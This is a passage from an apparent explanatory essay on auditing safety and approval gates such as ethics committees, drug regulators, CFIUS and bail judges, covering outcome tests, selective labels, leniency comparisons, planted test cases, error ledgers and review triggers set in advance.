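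The gap between the two judges' approval rates sets a minimum for their errors, even though nobody knows which claims were valid. If the judges received equally strong claims, the assumption most favorable to both is that 56% were valid, which puts each approval rate 35 points off. Under any other assumption, at least one judge is further off. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) also found that, in a statistical model that held constant many features of claimants, judges and offices, a typical claim's chance of approval still varied by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge.

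The inspector general nevertheless concluded that extreme rates alone do not show that decisions were wrong, because an appeals body agreed with most of the 24 most extreme judges more than 70% of the time. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the appeals body asks whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a legal error, so it could uphold opposite decisions on the same file. It had also reviewed as few as two decisions for some judges.

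Reviewers with few decisions can look like outliers by chance. Funnel plots, which *Benchmarking survival outcomes* describes as the standard approach to evaluating quality of care, account for this by widening the range of normal results for small institutions. If the true approval rate is 57%, a reviewer with ten decisions will usually approve between about 26% and 88%, and one with 300 decisions between 51% and 63%. These limits still exclude 5% of normal reviewers by chance, so an auditor should expect about 50 false alarms among 1,000 normal reviewers.

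An auditor can also send several committees the same application, as Goldman and Katz did with American ethics boards. England's Health Research Authority does this as an internal exercise. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two rounds. On a trial of Chinese herbal medicine, nine committees gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one. On a study of sleeping boxes for babies, the split was 15 to five. But these committees knew it was an exercise and couldn't question the researchers, who might have answered their concerns.

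In a third, more realistic test, researchers submitted the same trial of transfusion practices in premature babies to 12 committees whose members did not know that others had it too. Nine eventually approved it and three refused. All three objected to enrolling babies by default unless their parents opted out, which the researchers had decided in advance to defend. *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* explains that the Authority told staff who recognised the duplicates about the test. The test included only committees whose chairs had agreed to take part in such a process, so the least confident committees may have stayed out. The chance of approval depended partly on which committee reviewed the trial, but the test can't show which side was right about consent.

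### Comparing how approved cases turn out

An audit can also compare what happens after approval. If one office sets a higher approval threshold than another, its approved candidates should cause fewer problems. Economists have used this *outcome test* to look for discrimination in lending, for example by checking whether loans to minority applicants are repaid more often. The test can mislead because it measures the average approved case, while the threshold affects only borderline ones.

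Imagine two drug offices that both approve anything with less than a 10% chance of serious harm, and that each receive 100 candidates.

| | Candidates at 1% risk | At 9% | At 30% | Approval rate | Average risk of approved drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 5% |
| Office B | 72 | 8 | 20 | 80% | 1.8% |

Office A and Office B use the same threshold but receive different candidates, so Office A looks stricter when judged by approval rates and Office B looks stricter when judged by outcomes.

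*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) proposes the threshold test as a remedy, which estimates each group's threshold and its spread of risks together. The test showed that the simple outcome test can mislead in practice when it was applied to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) suggests an easier method, which is to run both the approval-rate test and the outcome test. Under a common assumption about how risks are spread, they cannot both be wrong, so an auditor can trust them when they agree. They disagree for the two offices, so an auditor should withhold judgement. All these tests need a measurable outcome, so they suit drugs and loans much better than questionnaires.

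### Following the whole path

Much of a gate's effect occurs before or after the formal decision. The two hypothetical gates below have similar approval rates among the cases they decide.

| | Gate X | Gate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries | 100 | 100 |
| Submissions | 90 | 30 |
| Withdrawn or abandoned during review | 5 | 10 |
| Refused | 5 | 2 |
| Approved | 80 | 18 |
| Approved as a share of decisions | 94% | 90% |
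| Approved as a share of enquiries | 80% | 18% |

An auditor who recorded only decisions would barely be able to tell a working safety review from a de facto ban. The auditor also needs the date of each enquiry, submission, request for changes, reply, withdrawal and decision, with a reason for each withdrawal. These extra records take little effort to keep.

The American government already publishes most of the data needed to audit one secretive review process. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. In 2025 it received 207 notices of deals and investigated 114, but only two cases reached a presidential decision. Companies withdrew 61 notices, refiled 51 of those and abandoned the other ten deals. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), a law firm, three of the ten were abandoned for commercial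 reasons. In the other seven, the committee had found no way to reduce the risk or the companies would not accept its terms. These seven were in effect refusals, although the statistics count them as withdrawals.

Official waiting times need similar care. CFIUS reports a median of 91 days for cases closed after an investigation, but this excludes government shutdowns, which stopped the clock for more than 120 days in total. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) reports that companies withdrew and refiled 18% of notices in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. A refiled notice starts a new clock, so one deal can appear as two reviews of normal length. Boston University's ethics board avoids some of this confusion by reporting the days a study spends with the board separately from the days it spends with the researchers.

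Congress requires CFIUS to publish counts of withdrawals and refilings, and to explain the delay if it takes more than ten working days on average to respond to a notice. The law also keeps individual filings confidential, including the fact that a company has filed. A government that reviews AI models in secret could publish the same kinds of totals without naming a model.

Merger control gives an idea of how much an approval rate can miss. Linklaters' *The Phase 2 deal mortality meter* counts British mergers that companies abandoned or had to undo as well as those the authority prohibited. On that measure, about 70% of the deals that reached an in-depth review from 2019 onwards failed, more than twice the rate from 2014 to 2017. The measure leaves out deals that companies dropped before that stage. VoxEU describes a 2007 survey of lawyers which found that for every merger the authorities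 blocked or modified, companies abandoned or altered about five others. The ratio rests on lawyers' memories, and competition officials would count most of those five as successes, since the law is meant to discourage harmful mergers. An ethics board or an AI regulator could say the same of abandoned projects, so an auditor has to find out what kinds of projects they were.

### Warning signs

Each of these signs is a reason to examine some files. None is proof of a miscalibrated gate, because each has an innocent explanation.

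| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A long run of refusals | Few of the candidates were acceptable, or one applicant kept resubmitting the same flawed idea | Number of separate applicants and projects |
| The approval rate falls although the mix of cases is steady | Applications of each type got worse | Old applications given to current reviewers |
| The approval rate rises while applications fall | Guidance improved and weak applicants dropped out, or funding dried up | Former applicants' reasons for stopping |
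| Few enquiries become submissions | Staff talked people out of bad ideas early | What staff told people who never applied |
| Withdrawals follow reviewers' comments | Applicants discovered real faults, or their money ran out | Whether the project went ahead elsewhere |
| More rounds of changes before approval | Projects became more complicated | Whether later rounds raise points that reviewers could have raised at the start |
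| Old cases pile up while finished ones look quick | Applicants are slow to reply | Days with the reviewer and days with the applicant |
| Two reviewers in one office differ widely | One of them gets the hardest cases | How the office assigns cases |
| Nearly everything passes, quickly and unchanged | Applicants screen their own projects well | Drafts, informal advice and problems after approval |
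| Approvals cluster just before a deadline | Doubtful cases take longest | Later problems with those approvals |

The last two signs point towards leniency. An auditor hired because of complaints will rarely hear about them, since successful applicants don't complain.

Several signs of a de facto ban are stronger evidence than one, but only if no other single cause would easily explain them all. A funding cut, for example, could reduce applications, increase withdrawals and slow applicants' replies. A funding cut is a much weaker explanation for the combination of falling submissions, long waits on the reviewer's side and projects moving abroad.

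### When there are few cases

Some review processes handle so few cases that approval counts are nearly useless, as with the FDA's list of sunscreen ingredients. Under the same assumptions as before, eight applications without an approval would happen about 8% of the time, which is only weak evidence of a de facto ban. But the agency took between six and 13 years to give its first answer on those ingredients, a delay long enough to show a problem without a statistical test.

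Each day a case stays pending adds evidence about whether policy has changed. The US government's first two restrictions on AI models lasted 18 and 13 days. If restrictions end at a steady daily rate, a third has about a 7% chance of lasting more than 90 days and a 4% chance of lasting more than 120, after allowing for the uncertainty in estimating that rate from two cases. One model held for four months would therefore be a clearer sign of a changed policy than any count of approvals available so far. The steady-rate assumption is crude, since a model that alarms officials will take longer than one that doesn't.

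A period without approvals can also be evidence of a de facto ban. If a field normally produces two acceptable applications a year and nine out of ten should pass, the chance of three years without a single approval is about 0.5%. This calculation requires an estimate of how many people would have applied if the review process had not deterred them, because a process that deters everyone receives no applications.

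### Why a target rate backfires

An institution that monitors its approval rate may be tempted to set a target for it, such as approving 70% of studies. This does no damage when 70% of studies are acceptable. If that share drops to 40%, even a board with perfect judgement has to approve 30 bad studies in every 100 to hit the target. If it rises to 90%, the board has to refuse 20 good ones.

Reviewers can also meet an approval-rate target without changing what they approve. They can advise weak applicants to withdraw before a formal refusal, as happens at the surveillance court and CFIUS, or leave awkward cases pending. Both practices make the record less useful to an auditor.

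According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, American disability judges must be free from pressure to decide a particular percentage of cases in a particular way. But monitoring their approval rates may affect their decisions even without a target. Auditors examined the judges with the most extreme rates in 2012 and again in 2017, and between 2010 and 2023 the number of judges who approved more than 70% of claims fell by two-thirds. Some judges may have corrected a lenient standard and others may have wanted to avoid attention, but the approval rates would look the same in both cases.

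## Counting the errors in refused cases

People can see how an approved candidate turns out, but nobody learns whether a refused one would have done harm. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because earlier decisions determine which cases receive a label such as "safe" or "harmful". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem also affects lending, where testing algorithms only on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of their accuracy for all applicants.

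If the outcomes of refused applications are unknown, the share of all applications that were acceptable can be very uncertain. Suppose a board approves 60 of 200 applications, and five of the 60 turn out to be unacceptable. The 140 refused applications could all have been unacceptable or all acceptable, so the acceptable share of the 200 could be anything from 27.5% to 97.5%.

Refused candidates may not have turned out like approved ones with similar files, because reviewers often know things the file doesn't contain. For example, two studies may look identical on paper when only one of the researchers could explain to the board how to stop the trial in an emergency. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this situation mathematically and, for some measures of error, can give only a range. An exact estimate requires a record of everything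 relevant the decision-maker knew, and every type of case must have some chance of approval. Under a de facto ban, few or no cases have that chance, so an auditor needs other evidence about refused cases.

### The same case before two panels

Sending the same cases to two panels shows how often they disagree. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe a test they ran in 2014 as chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, and 166 papers completed both reviews. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. One committee was wrong about each of those 43, so at least 43 of the 332 decisions, or about 13%, were mistakes.

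The split decisions don't show whether the committees were too strict or too lenient. If each committee makes its mistakes independently, two very different situations would produce the 2014 results.

| | Papers that deserved a place | Deserving papers each committee accepted | Other papers each committee accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees too strict | 52% | 51% | 0% |
| Committees too lenient | 10% | 100% | 18% |

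Under the same assumption, a third committee would let us solve for all three unknowns from the numbers of papers with no, one, two and three acceptances. But panels often share prejudices. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, and so would always agree but still be wrong.

The conference repeated the test in 2021 and got a result close to that of 2014. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, about a third less than if they had decided at random, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

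Researchers can publish a rejected paper elsewhere, so its later success is visible. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the papers rejected in 2014 and found that those with higher review scores were later cited more. Among the accepted papers, scores and citations had no significant correlation. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Part of the contrast may arise because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which leaves less variation to correlate with citations.

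### Strict and lenient reviewers

When an office assigns cases to reviewers in rotation, comparing the reviewers can show how many borderline candidates are wrongly refused. Suppose a strict reviewer approves 60 of 100 candidates and a lenient one approves 80 of 100. Three of the strict reviewer's approvals turn out to be unacceptable, compared with eight of the lenient reviewer's. The two batches are alike on average, so the strict reviewer refuses about 20 candidates that the lenient one would approve. About five of those are unacceptable and 15 are acceptable.

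*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to American bail judges, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A released defendant may commit a crime, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict each defendant's risk. To compare it fairly with the judges, they started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, because their later behaviour was known. The algorithm chose which of these to jail until its jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and the researchers compared the crime rates.

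One of their simulations cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The judges were therefore making both errors, jailing some low-risk people while releasing some high-risk ones. An equivalent result for a safety gate would mean that reviewers could reduce both errors by ranking candidates better, without changing how many they approve. Those percentages are the largest gains from a simulation, and real judges might not follow the algorithm.

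The same variation can provide an estimate for all applicants, including those whom every reviewer would refuse. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) uses 595,186 New York cases decided by 268 judges. It plots each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, then extends the line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. It estimates that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released.

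They were testing a risk algorithm for racial bias, and found that it recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for equally risky Black defendants. An estimate based only on released defendants was 1.2 points lower, so the selective labels problem mattered little there. But New York judges released 73% of defendants, so the researchers had to extend the line only a short way. At a gate that approves 5% of candidates, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the line.

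*Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to these methods, sets out the main conditions. Cases must be assigned to reviewers at random or nearly so, and the assignment must affect the outcome only through the decision. Estimates of a reviewer's leniency are noisy when the reviewer handles few cases. The simple calculation above also requires that the lenient reviewer would approve everything the strict one does. If one reviewer distrusts surgery trials and the other distrusts drug trials, the extra approvals are not just the borderline cases. The method can't work if every reviewer refuses everything.

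### Refused in one country, used in another

A candidate that one country refuses may go into use elsewhere. Ataluren, sold as Translarna, is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The European Union approved it conditionally in July 2014 because patients had no other good treatment, although its effectiveness was uncertain. The FDA refused it about three years later. In March 2025 the EU decided not to renew the approval because the drug's effectiveness "has not been confirmed", according to the European Medicines Agency's page *Translarna*. The manufacturer then withdrew its last American application after the FDA warned that the data would probably not be enough for approval, as Fierce Pharma's *PTC shuts down FDA approval bid for troubled Duchenne med Translarna* reports.

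Europe's experience supports the FDA's refusal, but only moderately. Failing to confirm a benefit doesn't prove there is none, and both regulators relied largely on the same trials.

Later evidence supported pirfenidone, a drug for a deadly scarring of the lungs that the FDA had initially refused. The FDA had seen one successful and one unsuccessful trial and asked for another, while Japan and Europe approved the drug. *Management of patients with fibrosing interstitial lung diseases* reports that the new trial gave 555 patients either the drug or a placebo for a year. Lung capacity fell by an average of 235 millilitres with the drug and 428 with the placebo. *Pharmacological treatment of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Myllärniemi and Kaarteenaho, 2015) reports that a combined analysis with the earlier trials also found fewer deaths among patients on the drug. The FDA approved pirfenidone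 in 2014, more than four years after first turning it down.

The delay counts as a false rejection because the drug turned out to be acceptable. The decision may still have been reasonable, since half the evidence was negative and the trial that settled the question was the one the FDA had requested.

Refusals that were later reversed, like this one, are a biased sample of all refusals. If a regulator refuses 100 drugs, and companies resubmit ten and win approval for eight, we know that the regulator refused or delayed at least eight useful drugs, but we learn little about the 90 that companies gave up on.

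An auditor also has to check that a missing approval was a refusal. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) examined 814 American approvals for rare diseases. By the end of 2023, 271 of them had no European equivalent, but Europe had refused only nine. In most of the other cases companies had apparently never applied, perhaps because they expected too little profit. Counting every missing approval as a refusal would overstate the number of refusals thirtyfold.

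When the FDA and EMA both decide on a drug application, they usually agree. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, cite a study of 107 applications in which the two agencies reached the same decision in 91% to 98% of cases. That leaves two to ten disagreements to learn from.

### Releasing a few borderline candidates

Reviewers can also approve a random selection of the candidates they would normally refuse, and watch the results. Karlan and Zinman tested this with a South African lender in *Expanding Credit Access* (2007). After loan officers excluded the "egregiously uncreditworthy" (Innovations for Poverty Action, *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa*), the lender identified 787 rejected applicants and gave a randomly chosen group of them a second chance at a loan. Random choice matters because staff would otherwise pick the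 most promising applicants.

Borrowers who got the second chance were more likely to have a job and less likely to go hungry than applicants who were still refused, though they reported more stress. The loans made a profit, but substantially less than loans to more creditworthy customers, according to J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes. The lower profit doesn't count against the loans, because borderline customers are bound to be less creditworthy than average. If the lender wanted to make every profitable loan, its threshold was too strict.

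A safety gate could do something similar by releasing a drug at a few hospitals or an AI model to a few hundred users. But a small release can rule out only fairly common harms. If 20 releases cause no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

### Planted cases

A planted case avoids the selective labels problem because the auditor knows the right answer before submitting it. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston crime laboratory disguises its test samples. A separate quality team invents suspects with an online name generator, picks real street addresses, buys blood with a known alcohol content, and packs everything the way the police would. Of 973 samples submitted from 2015 to 2018, analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

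Disguising the test samples is important. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on samples they knew were tests. Disguised tests are still rare. According to CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, 98% of forensic laboratories in a 2014 survey reported testing their staff's accuracy, but only 10% used disguised cases.

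An auditor must also decide how to count non-answers. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes planted cases in which Houston's examiners judged whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never wrongly declared or ruled out a match, but they called 31% of the true matches and 74% of the true non-matches inconclusive. The laboratory did not count these as errors, and some were surely right, since the quality team had deliberately included damaged bullets.

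Safety reviewers can avoid a decision by asking for more data. If an auditor plants acceptable studies and counts only refusals as errors, a board that never approves any of them could appear to make no mistakes. The auditor should therefore decide in advance how long a planted study may stay pending before it counts as a false rejection.

A full test needs both acceptable and unacceptable cases, about as difficult as real ones. The earlier tests of American ethics boards used only flawed studies. An auditor could disguise old applications whose results are now known, and must stop any unacceptable planted study from going ahead if the board approves it.

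### A worked ledger

An error ledger combines the planted cases with the board's real decisions. Suppose a board receives 200 real applications in a year and approves 60. An auditor also submits 80 planted cases, 40 acceptable and 40 unacceptable. The board approves 24 of the acceptable ones (60%) and two of the unacceptable ones (5%).

With these two pass rates, the auditor can solve the approval-rate equation for the acceptable share:

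s = (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05) ≈ 45%

About 91 of the 200 real applications were therefore acceptable. The board approved 60% of them, or about 55, and refused the other 36. It also approved about 5% of the 109 unacceptable ones.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 55 | 36 | 91 |
| Unacceptable | 5 | 104 | 109 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

These figures are much less certain than they look, because they all depend on the board's true pass rate. With 24 passes out of 40, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 45% to 74%.

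| Pass rate for acceptable cases | Acceptable share | Acceptable candidates refused |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 63% | 70 |
| 60% | 45% | 36 |
| 74% | 36% | 19 |

The estimate of five false approvals is just as rough. The interval for the other pass rate runs from about 1% to 17%, which would mean between one and 23 false approvals.

The auditor can check the approved column against what happened to the 60 approved projects. If 15 of them turned out to be unacceptable instead of five, the planted unacceptable cases were probably too easy to spot. The auditor can then correct the ledger by starting from the 45 good approvals. If these are 60% of all the acceptable candidates, there were 75 acceptable candidates, and the board refused 30 of them.

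More planted cases would narrow the ranges. With 400 of each kind and the same pass rates, the interval for the acceptable share would run from 42% to 50%. But a board with 200 applications a year can't review 800 fake ones as well. Houston aims for planted cases equal to about 5% of its firearms caseload. At that rate, this board would see ten a year and need eight years to collect 80. Britain's ethics committees, which give a final opinion on nearly 4,000 studies a year, could together review about 200 planted cases a year at the same rate. This would measure the average committee's performance much better than any single committee's.

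### The marginal case

This board wrongly refused about seven times as many candidates as it wrongly approved. These totals don't show that its threshold is too strict, because they include cases that no sensible change of threshold would affect. Whether it is too strict depends on whether the candidates closest to the threshold are on the right side of it.

If a board states that a false approval is three times as bad as a false rejection, it should approve a candidate when the chance that the candidate is unacceptable is below 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. All three boards below state that ratio, and each has five false approvals and 36 false rejections among 200 applications.

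| | Unacceptable among the last 10 approved | Unacceptable among the first 10 refused | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board A | 1 | 1 | Too strict |
| Board B | 2 | 4 | About right |
| Board C | 4 | 5 | Too lenient |

"Last" and "first" refer to the reviewers' ranking by risk, so the table shows the riskiest candidates each board approved and the least risky ones it refused.

Suppose a false rejection counts as one unit of harm and a false approval as three. If Board A approved its ten borderline refusals, it would gain nine units from nine acceptable candidates and lose three from one unacceptable candidate. If Board B did the same, it would gain six units and lose 12, so it should leave its threshold alone. Board C should refuse its ten borderline approvals, which would avoid 12 units of harm and give up six. An auditor who looked only at the totals would have given all three boards the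 same advice.

This test requires reviewers to record an estimated risk or a vote count for each candidate when they decide. The auditor can then follow the barely approved candidates directly. Their rate of harm should be close to the tolerated rate, and a much lower rate suggests that the board could safely approve more. For the barely refused candidates, the auditor needs one of the other methods. Comparing strict and lenient reviewers is especially useful because it estimates the risk of borderline cases, and the South African loan study tested such cases directly.

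The test depends on how bad the board says each kind of error is. If Board A thought a false approval was 19 times as bad as a false rejection, it would tolerate only a 5% risk, and the same records would suggest that it was too lenient. The test can show whether a board follows its own stated values, but people still have to argue about whether those values are right.

### Objections to keeping a ledger

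A ledger will usually miss rare catastrophes. Suppose a board approves 60 projects a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster 100,000 times as bad as a false rejection. The board has a 94% chance of going ten years without a disaster, in which case its records would show no such harm. Yet the expected loss is 600 units a year, far more than the 36 units lost to false rejections in the worked example. Auditors should enter the expected loss from rare disasters separately, state the assumptions behind it, and update it after near misses. Where the harm is irreversible and the estimate is very uncertain, a board may reasonably give the rest of the ledger little weight.

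Counts can also give frequent small harms more weight than rare serious ones. Thirty-six delayed questionnaires look worse than one death if each counts as one error. The auditor can weight each error by the harm it causes, as Montazerhodjat and Lo did for drugs, and then check whether the conclusion holds under other plausible weights. This makes disagreements about the weights explicit, though it won't end them.

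Reviewers may learn to recognise planted cases. If they spotted five of the 40 acceptable ones in the worked ledger and approved all five, they approved only 19 of the other 35, or 54%, and the estimated acceptable share rises from 45% to 51%. The auditor should ask reviewers to report any case they suspect, leave out the ones they identified correctly, and keep replacing old cases. Applicants may also learn from planted cases. If they hear that a certain consent form always passes, they will copy it whether or not it suits their study. The equivalent problem in AI testing is a developer training a model on the test questions.

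Some refusals can't ethically be tested by going ahead with the refused activity, such as infecting volunteers with an untreatable disease. But planted cases and duplicate reviews expose nobody to the refused activity, and the reviewer comparison uses decisions already made. Expert judgement can fill some of the remaining gaps. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients whose treatment prevents anyone from observing their natural recovery. It scores predictions against real outcomes where these are clear and otherwise against experts' guesses about what would have happened. These guesses are imperfect, so a ledger should list such cases separately from those with known outcomes.

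### Triggers set in advance

Evidence of errors doesn't help if reviewers can explain it away. Before any results arrive, a review body can commit to dates and results that will force it to reconsider its threshold, whether to raise or lower it.

Reviewers at a gate that tolerates a 25% risk might commit to examining the next 50 candidates they barely approve. If the true rate is 25%, about 12 or 13 should turn out to be unacceptable. If seven or fewer do, the reviewers could check whether the gate is too strict, and if 19 or more do, whether it is too lenient.

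| True share that is unacceptable | Chance of a review for strictness | Chance of a review for leniency |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | under 0.1% |
| 25% | 5% | 3% |
| 40% | under 0.1% | 66% |

The two limits are not equally sensitive. A review body more concerned about false approvals could lower the upper limit, but it would have to accept more false alarms. The triggers should start a review instead of changing the threshold automatically, because they may result from chance or an unusual group of applicants.

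A renewal date alone is a weak trigger for ending an approval. Europe's conditional approval of Translarna had to be renewed every year, according to MedCity News (2026). The manufacturer announced in 2015 that the drug had failed another placebo-controlled trial, yet the approval lasted until 2025. EMA had asked for new studies to confirm the benefit, but no published rule specified in advance which result would end the approval. Such a rule might have ended it years earlier, or it might have removed the drug too hastily if the trial had been badly designed. The people who write the rule therefore also need to agree on the trial's design.

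Other events can also be triggers. A gate could promise to reconsider a refusal when a comparable regulator approves the same candidate or a better test becomes available, and to reconsider similar approvals after a serious injury. For pending cases, the trigger can be a set number of days, after which someone outside the gate must look at the file. In Houston, the quality team works separately from the analysts it tests and reports directly to senior management. If a gate gave its ledger to a similar team, reviewers would find it harder to move a limit just before they reached it, as some AI companies have done.
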